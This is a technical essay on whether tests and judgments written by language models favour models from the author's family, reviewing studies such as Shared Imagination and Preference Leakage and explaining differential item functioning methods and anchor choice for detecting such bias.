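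*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) also reports correlated errors in forecasting. The correlation was 0.68 between separate runs of one model and 0.40 between models from different families. The correlation between different models in the same family should fall somewhere between. By the usual formula for averaging correlated forecasts, ten runs of one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten models from different families are equivalent to about 2.2.

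The error correlations in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) are very weak evidence that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast alike, so they do not rule out differences between model families. The paper reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 questions, but it defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If half the events happen, and two forecasters pick their probabilities independently at random with a standard deviation of 0.25, their errors will still correlate at 0.8.

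### Questions about things that don't exist

Shared mistakes matter mainly when the answer key is wrong. Questions that no model can answer from knowledge help show whether a question can favor other models in its author's family in other ways. For *Shared Imagination* (2024), Zhou, Xiong and colleagues asked 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families to write multiple-choice questions about invented concepts and to name a "correct" answer to each. GPT-4o, for example, asked which celestial event heralds the return of a sage in the "Zorban faith".

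In each of 17 subjects, each of the 13 models wrote 20 questions directly and 20 based on a paragraph it had first made up, for a total of 8,840 questions. All the models then answered them in new sessions, with the options shuffled and without seeing the paragraphs. Since there were no facts to know, a model could do better than 25% only by picking up on how the author had written the question and its options.

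The models chose the author's answer on 54% of the direct questions and 86% of those based on a paragraph. Three researchers who tried 340 of the questions did much worse than the models. Picking the option that a model found most predictable was right on only about a third of the direct questions, so the models were using a less obvious cue. Older models such as GPT-NeoX scored near chance. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the newer models behave alike because they were trained on similar text.

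On the direct questions, most of the highest scores for each author went to that author or its relatives. This is good evidence that a question can favor a family even when no answer is factually right or wrong. But unrelated models also scored well above chance, so much of what a model puts into a question is common to models in general.

The family pattern disappeared on the questions based on a paragraph. The same four strong models, from three families, did slightly better than the rest on almost every author's questions. This change may be partly due to the high scores. An advantage of half a logit would raise a score from 54% to 66%, but only from 86% to 91%, so differences in ability could hide it more easily when scores are high.

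The order of the options also carried some information. When Zhou and colleagues kept the author's original order instead of shuffling, scores rose most for models answering their own direct questions, by as much as 10%. Shuffling takes almost no effort, so there is no reason to leave this advantage in a test.

The 13 models are now old. Real test questions are also based on facts, so a model has less need to rely on such cues. The experiment is best read as showing that the cues exist, but it doesn't measure how many points they add to an ordinary test.

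### Style passed on through training

A model can also acquire another model's habits by training on its answers, even if different companies made the two models. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a judge grades a model trained this way, which the paper calls a student.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers used each set of answers to train a separate copy of a small Mistral model, and did the same with a Qwen model. The three original models then compared pairs of the trained models on their answers to two sets of open-ended questions and judged which was better.

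The leakage score compares the win rates that two judges give the same student. Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student over Gemini's in 62% of cases, while Gemini picks GPT-4o's student in only 38%. The score is then 24%. When the two win rates average 50%, as here, the score equals the gap between them in percentage points.

For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. Li and colleagues then changed how the judges were related to the models that wrote the training data:

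| Who wrote the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, using different prompts | 22.3% |
| A sibling of the judge from the same series | 8.9% |
| A sibling of the judge from a different series | 2.8% |

The judge's preference for a student's style was almost as strong after two rounds of training, but much weaker when another model from the judge's family had written the data. GPT-4o can therefore favor a Mistral model trained indirectly on its answers more than GPT-4 Turbo favors GPT-4o's answers. For this kind of bias, training on another model's output seems to matter more than having the same developer.

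The last row of the table probably exaggerates how quickly the bias fades within a family. Its judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were weaker than the others. If a weak judge guesses more often, its win rates move towards 50% and the leakage score shrinks, even if the judge's preferences are the same.

The score also can't show whether both judges are biased or only one is, because when two students compete directly, one's wins are the other's losses. It doesn't detect preferences that the judges share, either. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the scores were −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students, so the two judges largely agreed about each other's students. That may be because neither was biased or because both favored the same style.

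Li and colleagues found that the judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers. The answers still carried traces of their source, since a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing only the formatting had nearly the same effect.

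This evidence is about grading and applies only partly to writing tests. A student that has picked up the author's style may find the author's questions easier to follow, but in *Silencer* wording was the smallest cause of self-bias and wrong answer keys were the largest. The grading experiment doesn't show whether students inherit their teacher's mistakes. Leakage was lowest on mathematics and other questions with definite answers.

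#### Judges and their siblings

Studies of judges grading ordinary models from their own families give mixed results. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) had a panel of open-weight models grade one another. Every family's answers received significantly more support from that family's judge than from the other judges.

Familiarity with the text seems to explain much of the family effect. On average, judges assigned each word or part of a word in their own family's answers about twice the probability they assigned in other families' answers. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated effect by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, which was still statistically significant.

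*Play Favorites* (2025), which used older models and adjusted for the quality of the answers, found that GPT and Claude judges favoured models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) checked whether DeepSeek v3.2, as a judge, favoured DeepSeek R1. The DeepSeek judge scored every model higher than a Gemini judge did, by about 0.13 points for R1 and 0.11 to 0.12 for the others. R1's extra 0.01 or so is too small to matter.

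*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports no consistent family advantage with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 as judges. The study graded only one GPT model and one Gemini model, so it tests self-preference rather than preference for other models in the same family. On one of its two measures, each judge did score its own model 0.05 or 0.06 higher than the other judge did.

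It seems likely that some judges favour other models from their own family, though less strongly than a judge can favour its own style, and that other judges don't. A developer who has a model judged by another from the same family reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

### The related models in *Silencer*

The most direct evidence on test writing would come from models taking tests written by other members of their family. *Silencer* includes some of these cases. It had seven models write tests, including two GPT models (GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) and three with Qwen ancestry (Qwen-Plus, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B). With all seven models taking all seven tests, 42 combinations involve a model taking another model's test. In eight of those, the two models are from the same family, two in the GPT family and six in the Qwen family.

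Yuan and colleagues' self-bias averages leave out these eight combinations. Their published matrix of biases covers them, but reading the eight values directly would be misleading, because each includes the answering model's result on a human-written test that may be contaminated. In mathematics, this affects the four combinations in which QwQ-32B or DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B takes a test written by another model in its family. In language understanding, it affects five, because GPT-4o's result on the human-written test was also suspect.

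We can avoid this problem by comparing values only within the same answering model, because the same human-test result enters each of them and cancels out. For QwQ-32B, for example, we can compare its bias on the tests written by its two Qwen relatives with its bias on the tests written by the GPT models, Claude and Gemini.

Even then, the eight values are not independent, because they come from only two families and the same few tests and models appear in several of them. If there were no family advantage, and each family's result were equally likely to be above or below zero, both would still be above zero one time in four. The grouping is also less clear for DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B, which started as a Qwen model and was then trained on a DeepSeek model's answers. A positive average over the eight values would be a reason to run a larger study, with several siblings in each of many families,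 but it wouldn't establish that models gain an advantage on tests their relatives wrote.

### Why search tests show so little

The best evidence against a family advantage from writing the test comes from search. *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* compared 31 search systems, some of which use a GPT model to rank passages, on real queries and on model-written ones, including some by GPT-4. People labelled which passages were relevant. Every type of system scored higher on the model-written queries, but the GPT-based systems showed no systematic extra gain on the queries GPT-4 wrote.

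Rahmani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SynDL*, extended the test to 1,988 queries, 500 of them model-written, and had GPT-4 label 637,063 query-passage pairs. They report that GPT-based systems didn't rise in the ranking. This is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the five best systems all prompted a language model and held the same five places under human labels and GPT-4's. A system already ranked first can't rise, so the ranking wouldn't show an increase in its lead.

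Rahmani and colleagues' 2025 regression, which found a small extra gain for GPT-based systems under GPT-4's labels, also estimated whether GPT-4 graded more generously on queries it had written. It graded more generously on one measure (+0.026) and less generously on the other (−0.040). Both results are probably best ignored, because they were barely significant and the analysis treats results on the same query as independent, even though GPT-4 wrote few of the queries.

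Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, found a much larger effect from labelling, though mostly not one of family. They had Gemini models label passages and then scored several rankings by these labels. One of the rankings was the best possible order of the available passages according to human labels. Two others came from the same ranking method, run with different language models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores for the 2019 queries were:

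| Ranking | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels | Gemini 1.5 Flash's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best order by human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 | 0.876 |
| By FLAN-UL2 | 0.734 | 0.928 | 0.914 |
| By Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 | 0.961 |

The FLAN-UL2 ranking is 0.158 behind the best human-based order under human labels, but 0.064 ahead of it under Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels. Language models as a group therefore gain 0.222 on that order. A close relative of the labeling model gains far less beyond this. Gemini 1.5 Flash leads FLAN-UL2 by 0.013 under human labels, by 0.019 under those of its sibling, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and by 0.047 under its own. On the 2020 queries, Pro's labels added 0.035 to Flash's lead, and Flash's own labels added 0.047.

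The gain for language models as a group comes partly from how the comparison is set up. The best order uses the human labels, including any mistakes in them, so it must do worse when a different judge does the labelling. The comparison between FLAN-UL2 and Gemini doesn't have this problem, but Google made both models, so it can't show how a judge would treat a rival company's model.

These results make sense if we treat relevance labels as the answer key of a search test. Labeling passages is nearly the same job as ranking them, so a model that labels and a model that ranks are likely to make the same mistakes. When a model writes only the query, the people who label the passages decide what counts as a good result, so the main source of author advantage in *Silencer* is absent.

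GPT-4 also had little room to shape the queries, which averaged about 11 words. It wrote each one to fit a passage from a random sample, so it had little control over the subject, and experts then kept only 18 of the 49. The search systems rank existing passages instead of composing answers, and they often combine a language model with older methods such as keyword matching, which weakens any family resemblance to GPT-4.

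Style seems to matter little in this kind of test, even when a model does the labelling. Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite human-written passages and Gemini 1.5 Pro label both versions. Gemini 1.5 Pro didn't give the rewritten passages higher marks, although the two models belong to the same family.

The search studies are therefore good evidence that a short query, written for a given passage and labelled by people, gives little or no advantage to models from its author's family. They are much weaker evidence about a mathematics or law test in which the author also decides which answers are correct. That step can change the results a lot. When the 2024 study replaced human labels with a rule that only the passage each query was written for counted as relevant, agreement with the ranking on real queries fell from 0.82 to 0.16, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

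## How differential item functioning is measured

Companies that test people have long had to determine whether one group does better on a question because it knows more or because the question suits it for some other reason. To find out, Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American test maker, checks questions for differential item functioning (DIF), the gap between equally able groups described in the first section. The same method can be applied to language models by treating the family of the model that wrote the test as one group and all other models as the other.

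### Ability, DIF and unfairness

An item shows DIF if, at some level of ability,

P(pass | ability, author's family) ≠ P(pass | ability, other models)

A gap in raw pass rates, which testers call impact, isn't enough to show differential item functioning (DIF). Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, gives results for 1,500 students on a 31-item mathematics test. On one item, 63% of males and 58% of females answered correctly, but once students were matched on total score, the remaining difference could easily have been due to chance. On another, females led by only 47% to 44%, but the DIF was statistically significant. Females had scored slightly lower on the whole test, so even a small lead was surprising.

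DIF doesn't prove that an item is unfair, because fairness depends on what the item should measure. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) gives the example of a question about breast cancer that women find easier than equally knowledgeable men do. The question is fair in a licensing test for nurses if all nurses ought to know the answer, but it might not be fair in a test of general knowledge.

Matching on a total score can also produce DIF on a good item. If a mathematics test is mostly algebra, students with equal totals are well matched on algebra but perhaps poorly matched on geometry, so the few geometry items may show DIF. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, looked for words that predict DIF in about 42,000 school test items. Many of the words they found came from minor topics that the test plan included on purpose.

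The same problem arises in the earlier example of an author that fills a biology test with genetics questions. Each item may show DIF in favour of the author's family, but reviewing the items one by one would reveal nothing wrong, because any fault is in the mix of topics. DIF from a wrong answer key is easier to judge, since no test is meant to reward models for sharing the author's mistake.

DIF is uniform if it favours the same group by the same amount, in logits, at every level of ability. In non-uniform DIF, the advantage changes with ability and may even switch to the other group. A wrong answer key could cause non-uniform DIF, since it tends to help the weaker members of the author's family but not the strongest.

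### The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio

The most widely used method comes from medical statistics (Mantel and Haenszel, 1959). *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) describes its use on test items. The analyst sorts the models into bands of similar ability, usually by total score, and counts each group's passes and failures on the item within each band.

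Suppose there are three bands, each with 10 models from the author's family and 30 others. The results on one item are:

| Ability band | Family passes (A) | Family failures (B) | Other passes (C) | Other failures (D) | A × D ÷ N | B × C ÷ N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 6 | 6 | 24 | 2.400 | 0.900 |
| Middle | 7 | 3 | 15 | 15 | 2.625 | 1.125 |
| High | 9 | 1 | 24 | 6 | 1.350 | 0.600 |
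| Total | 20 | 10 | 45 | 45 | 6.375 | 2.625 |

N is the number of models in the band, here 40. The common odds ratio, written alpha, divides one total by the other:

alpha = Σ (A × D ÷ N) ÷ Σ (B × C ÷ N) = 6.375 ÷ 2.625 = 2.43

The family's odds of passing are therefore about 2.4 times those of other models with similar ability. An alpha of 1 would mean no DIF. ETS converts alpha to its own scale of item difficulty:

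Delta = −2.35 ln(alpha) = −2.35 × 0.887 = −2.09

Here the author's model family is the reference group, ETS's term for the group presumed to have an advantage. A negative Delta means the item favours the reference group, and a positive Delta means it favours the other group.

To test whether chance could have produced the result, we first calculate how many passes the family would be expected to get if the group made no difference, which is its proportional share of the passes in each band. In the low band, 10 of the 40 models passed and a quarter of the models are from the family, so its expected number of passes is 2.5. The expected total over the three bands is 2.5 + 5.5 + 8.25 = 16.25. The family actually got 20 passes, 3.75 more than expected.

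The variance of that excess in each band is

V = (family models × other models × all passes × all failures) ÷ (N² × (N − 1))

which adds up to 1.44 + 1.90 + 1.11 = 4.46. The test statistic is

chi-square = (|excess| − 0.5)² ÷ ΣV = 3.25² ÷ 4.46 = 2.37

The 0.5 is a continuity correction, which adjusts for passes being counted in whole numbers. A chi-square of 2.37 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.12, so if the item favoured neither group, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in eight.

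### Logistic regression

The odds ratio works best for uniform DIF, because it averages over the bands and an advantage that changes direction can cancel out. Logistic regression can test for both kinds. The analyst fits three models to the results on an item, with "family" equal to 1 for the author's family and 0 for everyone else:

1. logit P(pass) = b0 + b1 × ability
2. logit P(pass) = b0 + b1 × ability + b2 × family
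3. logit P(pass) = b0 + b1 × ability + b2 × family + b3 × ability × family

If the second equation fits significantly better than the first, the item has uniform DIF, and b2 is its size in logits. If the third fits significantly better than the second, the advantage depends on ability.

With the three bands coded as −1, 0 and 1, the second equation gives b2 = 0.90 for the worked item, close to the logarithm of the odds ratio, 0.89. In the third equation b3 is −0.09, so the family's advantage hardly changes across bands. On an item that the author wrote, b2 is the extra term that the first section added to the Rasch model, though here it applies to the whole family.

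### Comparing item parameters

Item response theory, the family of statistical models that includes the Rasch model, estimates ability and item difficulty together. With a discrimination value for each item, the equation is

logit P(pass) = a × (ability − b)

where b is the difficulty and a is how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. The analyst estimates a and b separately for each group. A difference in b alone means uniform DIF, and a difference in a means non-uniform DIF. To test the difference in difficulty, the analyst divides it by its standard error, √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two estimates.

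The two sets of estimates must be on the same scale before they can be compared. When the groups are estimated separately, software usually sets the average ability in each to zero. If the author's family is really half a logit more able, this hides the difference and makes every item look half a logit easier for that family. Analysts align the scales using anchor items, which they assume favour neither group, and the results depend heavily on choosing these items well.

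Each group has a curve that plots the chance of passing the item against ability, and the area between the two curves measures the size of the DIF. For uniform DIF, this area equals the difference in the item's difficulty between the groups. Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026), in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, multiply the area by the item's discrimination to put it on the same logit scale as the odds ratio.

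### When is DIF large?

ETS classifies DIF as moderate from a Delta of 1 and large from 1.5, whichever group the item favours. Dividing these thresholds by 2.35 converts them to 0.426 and 0.638 logits. If unrelated models pass an item half the time, equally able family members would pass it about 60% of the time at the first threshold and 65% at the second. The half-logit author advantage in the earlier example equals a Delta of about 1.2, which is moderate DIF.

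ETS also takes chance into account. As Zieky describes the rule, items fall into three classes:

- **A (little or no DIF):** Delta is smaller than 1, or not significantly different from 0.
- **B (small to moderate):** all items that are in neither A nor C.
- **C (the greatest differences):** Delta is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1.

These sizes are absolute values. ETS staff may put a class C item in a test only if the test plan requires it and a second reviewer agrees. The worked item is in class A even though its Delta has an absolute value well above 1.5, because its DIF isn't statistically significant.

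Both parts of the rule are needed because even trivial differences can be statistically significant in a very large sample. In a health survey of 180,553 adolescents, Cichrová and colleagues found statistically significant age-related DIF on six of eight questions, but concluded that it was big enough to matter on only two.

The choice of measure can also change how large DIF appears. On a biology test for 1,407 medical school applicants, an item about childhood diseases showed DIF by gender. Under the older thresholds, that DIF counted as negligible, moderate or large, depending on the measure. Cichrová and colleagues proposed new thresholds for several measures to reduce such conflicts, and kept the thresholds of 1 and 1.5 for Delta.

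### Why 120 models are too few for one item

The worked item's odds ratio has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 6.5, so the results are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage for the family to a large advantage. At the same pass rates, it would take about 180 models to bring the p-value below 0.05 and nearly 400 to put the item in class C.

DIF analyses of human tests use far larger samples. Maeda and Lu say that an analysis needs at least hundreds of test-takers in each group, if not thousands, and the items in their gender analysis averaged more than 1,300 test-takers of each sex. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the rule for class C often has low detection rates even in large samples.

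Adding more unrelated models doesn't help much, because the 30 family members limit the precision. Even an unlimited number would shrink the standard error by only about 15%. A developer may also not have 30 distinct models to include. If several are versions of one another and give nearly the same answers, they count for fewer than 30 independent test-takers, and the p-value of 0.12 is too low.

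False positives also tend to look large in small samples. With 120 models, Delta must reach about 2.3 to be significant, so any item that passes the significance test will also appear to have large DIF. In simulations by Cichrová and colleagues with up to 200 test-takers, about 5% of the items without DIF were significant, and about four-fifths of those had effects in the "large" range.

Dropping the significance test can produce many false positives. Truong and Koyejo illustrate DIF analysis for AI with two groups of 100 simulated models and 30 items, five of them with a planted difference of 0.8 logits. Their code flags an item if its odds ratio is above 1.5 or below 1/1.5. With groups of that size, it would flag roughly one in five of the items with no planted difference by chance alone.

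### Testing many items at once

Checking 500 items for DIF takes 500 significance tests. If none of the items had DIF, about 25 would still have p-values below 0.05. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a report from the testing company ACT, warns that when only about 5% of items are flagged, a sizeable share of the flags could be false.

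Two corrections are common. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of items, m, which makes even one false flag unlikely. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 ÷ m, the second with 2 × 0.05 ÷ m, and so on. It flags every item up to the last one that meets its threshold. This allows some false flags but is designed to keep them to about 5% of flags on average.

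On the mathematics test that Briggs analysed, eight of the 31 items have p-values below 0.05. Four remain significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction and two after a Bonferroni correction. One of the four has a Delta of 0.85, which counts as negligible. The sample of 1,500 students was large enough to detect some items even after correction. With 120 models, correcting for 500 items would leave almost no chance of detecting an item like the one in the worked example.

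### Pooling an author's items

To learn whether an author favoured its family, we don't need to know which of its items did so. We can treat all of its items as one bundle and run a single test. *Improving test equity*, a research report on the GRE admissions test, does this for groups of items that share a feature suspected of causing DIF. It uses a method called SIBTEST, which compares average scores within each band:

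beta = Σ w × (family's average score − other models' average score)

The weight w is the share of all models in the band. For the worked item, the family's lead is 20, 20 and 10 percentage points in the three bands, so beta is 0.17. For a bundle, the score is the number of the author's items that a model passes, and the ability bands come from items outside the bundle.

Pooling items increases statistical power because a consistent advantage adds up faster than chance variation. Suppose an author wrote 50 items, each with the same overall pass rates as the worked item, but with an average excess of only 0.75 family passes, or a family lead of about 3 percentage points at equal ability. The standard deviation of the excess on one item is √4.46 = 2.11, so no single item would stand out. Over 50 items, the excess adds up to 37.5. If results on different items are independent after adjusting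 for ability, the standard deviation of the total is 2.11 × √50 = 14.9. The total excess is then 2.5 standard deviations, with a p-value of about 0.01.

The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. A model that is strong in the topic the author writes about most will pass more of the author's items, whatever its family. If this produces a correlation of just 0.05 between a model's results on any two of the author's items, after allowing for ability, the standard deviation rises to about 28 and the same excess has a p-value of about 0.18. At that correlation, adding items by this author could not make an advantage of this size significant, but adding models could. A safer test calculates how far each model's bundle score is above or below what its ability predicts, then compares these differences between the family and the other models. It treats each model as one observation,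 however many items the model took.

A bundle can hide DIF if some items favour the family and others hurt it, because their effects cancel out. That is acceptable here, since an author advantage is by definition the net effect over the whole test. The analyst needs to choose the bundle by authorship before seeing the results, because picking the items that seem to favour the family and then testing them together would almost guarantee a significant result.

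### Purification

All of these methods can give misleading results if the score used for matching includes items with DIF. Suppose the author wrote 20 of a test's 60 items, and each of those 20 is 0.9 logits easier for the author's family than for other models. The other 40 have no DIF. The author's items make up a third of the test, so they raise the family's apparent ability by about 0.3 logits. The analyst then compares family members with unrelated models that are 0.3 logits more able. As a result, the author's items seem to favour the family by only 0.6 logits, and the other 40 seem to favour the unrelated models by 0.3.

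Purification is meant to undo this. The analyst tests every item, removes the flagged ones from the matching score, estimates ability again from the remaining items and retests all of them. ETS does this once before the final analysis. The program *lordif*, which Briggs describes, repeats the cycle until two consecutive rounds flag the same items. It keeps the flagged items when estimating ability, but estimates their difficulty and discrimination separately for each group. In the example, if purification flagged exactly the author's 20 items, the estimates would return to 0.9 and 0.

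Zwick found that purification improves detection when most of the DIF runs in one direction, but can worsen it when DIF in the two directions balances out. She recommends it when the pattern is unknown. DIF should usually run mostly in one direction on a test by one author, but may be closer to balanced on a test that combines items from several authors, since each author's items could favour a different family.

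With few models, purification often removes the wrong items. In the 60-item example, with 120 models and a standard error of about 0.5 logits per item, the first round would flag four or five of the author's 20 items and about four of the 40 clean ones, so the matching score would hardly improve. Analysts of model-written tests have an advantage over ETS because they usually know who wrote each item and can leave all of the author's items out of the matching score from the start. This requires enough items written by someone else. If the author wrote most of the test, the clean items stand out and purification removes them first.

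## Why a test written by one model hides its bias, and what reveals it

If one model wrote the whole test, no items remain for an unbiased matching score, and DIF analysis can't measure how much the test favours that model's family on average, however many models take it. The argument runs as follows:

1. DIF analysis compares members of the author's family with other models of equal ability.
2. It estimates ability from results on the same test.
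3. An advantage of the same size on every item raises the family's estimated ability by that amount and leaves no item standing out.
4. The analysis therefore misses the average advantage and detects only how the advantage varies between items.

Premise 1 is the definition of differential item functioning (DIF). Premise 2 describes a choice, so the remedy is to choose differently. Premise 3 follows from arithmetic.

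Suppose a model writes a 50-item test, and every member of its family gains 0.4 logits on each item. The family and the unrelated models are equally able, and all the items have difficulty 0. An unrelated model of ability 0 passes about 25 items. A family member of the same ability passes about 30, or 60%, as would an unrelated model of ability 0.4. The analyst treats these two models as equally able because their scores match. Both pass any given item 60% of the time, so the odds ratio is 1 on all 50 items, and the analyst overestimates the family's ability by 0.4 logits without detecting the bias.

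The difficulties of the items make no difference to this. Write easiness for difficulty with its sign reversed, and *d* for the family's extra logits on an item. Then for any number *c*,

(ability + *c*) + easiness + (*d* − *c*) = ability + easiness + *d*

Adding any constant *c* to the ability of every family member and subtracting it from the DIF of every item leaves every prediction unchanged. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, explain that data alone cannot determine *c*, however much there is, but that one item known to be free of DIF is enough. Briggs calls this ambiguity the fundamental problem of DIF analysis. If every item on a test is biased against a group, scores from that test cannot separate the bias from a real difference in ability.

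The shift doesn't change the differences between items, because *c* cancels when we subtract one item's DIF from another's. If the family gains 0.8 logits on half of the author's items and nothing on the rest, the estimates are about +0.4 for the first half and −0.4 for the rest. The difference of 0.8 is correct, but the estimates average to about zero, so they show no overall advantage.

If items also differ in discrimination, an advantage hides completely only when it is proportional to each item's discrimination. Suppose the advantage is 0.4 logits on every item, the discriminations are 0.5 and 1.5, and the ability estimate is 0.4 too high. The model would then do 0.2 logits better than predicted on the low-discrimination items and 0.2 worse on the others. An analyst could recover the 0.4 from this pattern only by assuming that the advantage is the same on every item, which the results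 can't confirm.

### When the author wrote only part of the test

Now suppose the same author wrote half of the items and people wrote the other half, and the human-written items favour no family. As in the 60-item example of the previous section, matching on the total score overestimates the family's ability by about 0.2 logits. The author's items therefore show DIF of 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2, and the human-written items show a spurious DIF of −0.2.

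The split depends on how much of the test the author wrote. These figures assume that the author's items and the others are about equally difficult:

| Author's share of the test | Apparent DIF on its items | Apparent DIF on the other items |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.36 | −0.04 |
| 50% | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| 90% | +0.04 | −0.36 |
| 100% | 0 | (none) |

The gap between the two kinds of item is 0.4 in each of the first three rows. But at 90%, an analyst who didn't know who wrote each item would conclude that a few odd items are biased against the family, and might well delete them, even though they are the only neutral items.

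None of these figures reaches 0.426 logits, where ETS begins to call DIF moderate. Even the true value of 0.4 is just below it. An item-by-item review could therefore pass every item as negligible on a test that raises the family's score by 10 percentage points. ETS designed its rule to screen single items, but the small effects add up on a test by one author because they all favor the same family.

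The standard methods make this assumption even when nobody states it. According to *Item Response Theory* (2021), the Mantel-Haenszel procedure assumes that every item except the one under study is free of DIF. Leaving the studied item out of the matching score hardly helps if 24 other items by the same author remain in it.

*Anchor Point Selection* (Strobl, Kopf and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about comparing each item with all the others. This method relies on DIF in one direction balancing DIF in the other, and it produces many false alarms when they don't balance, as when a model writes a test that favours its own family.

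### Choosing the anchor

The analyst uses the human-written half as the anchor, estimating ability from those items alone. The family and the unrelated models then have equal estimated ability, and the family's full 0.4 advantage appears on the items the author model wrote.

The analyst could also anchor on the author's half. The family would then look 0.4 logits more able, and the human-written items would seem biased against it by 0.4. Both accounts fit the response matrix equally well. The reason to prefer the human-written anchor is who wrote which items, which the matrix does not record.

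A bad anchor can make most of a test look biased. *Differential Item Functioning: Methodological Advances in Detection, Identification, and Interpretation* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) gives an example of five items with true DIF of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. If the analyst anchors on the last item, which assumes it has no DIF, the estimates become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0. The three unbiased items then appear to have the largest DIF, the most biased item appears to have none, and the estimate of the group's average ability is 0.8 too high.

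Something similar happened with a real exam. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) compares two groups of students who answered 13 items in back-to-back sessions. With the first item as the anchor, almost all the others seemed to differ in difficulty between the groups. With another anchor, only three items differed much, including the first.

Statistical procedures can search for an anchor, but they must start from an assumption about which items are sound. Wallin and Huang point out that each round of purification uses the current anchor to select the next one, so the procedure can end up with an anchor made of biased items. Strobl and colleagues say that with real data there is no way to check whether the choice of anchor worked.

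Test builders who use language models seldom need such a search, because they usually know the source of each item. They can also get new items from a different source before giving the test.

### The crossed design

Items by a rival model make a doubtful anchor, because the rival's own family may gain on them. A crossed design deals with this by having every family answer items by every author, including people. The Rasch model then needs one extra term:

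logit P(pass) = ability + easiness + gain(family, author)

Each answering model has an ability, and each item has an easiness. Each pair of model family and item author also has a gain, which is the extra logits that family gets on that author's items. We set the gain to zero for human-written items, so the other gains are measured relative to them.

Suppose families A and B have the following results:

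| Who wrote the items | A's lead over B, in logits |
|---|---|
| A | +0.5 |
| B | −0.1 |
| People | +0.2 |

If the human-written items are neutral, A is 0.2 logits more able than B. A's lead grows by 0.3 on the items it wrote. On the items B wrote, A trails by 0.1, so B also gains 0.3.

Without the human-written items, we have only the leads of +0.5 and −0.1. All of these explanations then fit perfectly:

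| A's true lead in ability | A's gain on its own items | B's gain on its own items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |

The two gains must add up to 0.6, but we can't tell from the results how much each model gained. Either company could claim that its own model gained nothing and the other's gained the full 0.6. With only two models, the first section's formula for author advantage can't separate the gains either.

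#### Adding a third family

Items written by a third family, C, can replace the human-written ones. If C's items favour neither A nor B, A's lead over B on them is its true lead in ability, and we can calculate the two gains as before. We can use A's and B's items in the same way to measure C's gain.

This comparison assumes that C is neutral, which it may not be. For example, C's developer may have trained it on A's answers, and then C's items might suit A better than B. Adding items from a fourth author, D, partly tests the assumption. A's lead over B should be the same on C's items as on D's, apart from chance. If it isn't, at least one of the two sets favours A or B.

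Agreement between C and D is weaker evidence than disagreement. If A, C and D all learned from much the same text and B didn't, the items written by C and D could favour A equally, and the analyst would mistake that bias for ability. Human-written items are useful because they are less likely to have the same bias.

#### Existing studies that come close

*Silencer* has nearly the right design. Seven models each wrote a test and took all seven, as well as human-written tests. But the paper analyses the results as ratios instead of fitting abilities, easiness and gains together.

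Xu, Jin and colleagues fit a Rasch model to the MathDuels results. They leave out each model's attempts at its own problems, so a model can't raise its rating by solving them. This also removes the results that would show how much a model gains on problems it wrote.

MathDuels includes models' attempts at problems written by their relatives. Its 19 entries include five from OpenAI and four from Google, and some are the same model at different settings, so GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort answers problems written by GPT-5.4 with low effort. About 22% of the problems each OpenAI entry attempts come from another OpenAI entry, while Kimi K2.5 attempts none from a relative. The statistical model used to calculate ratings has no term for whether solver and author belong to the same family, so any family advantage counts as ability. If OpenAI's models gained 0.4 logits on one another's problems,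 their ratings would rise by very roughly 0.09 logits, or about 15 points on the MathDuels scale.

That is small beside the 54 points that separate the top two solvers, which come from different companies. But a little over 1,000 of the 10,062 attempts were at problems written by a model from the solver's developer. Adding a single term for those attempts would give a first estimate of the family advantage on mathematics with little extra work.

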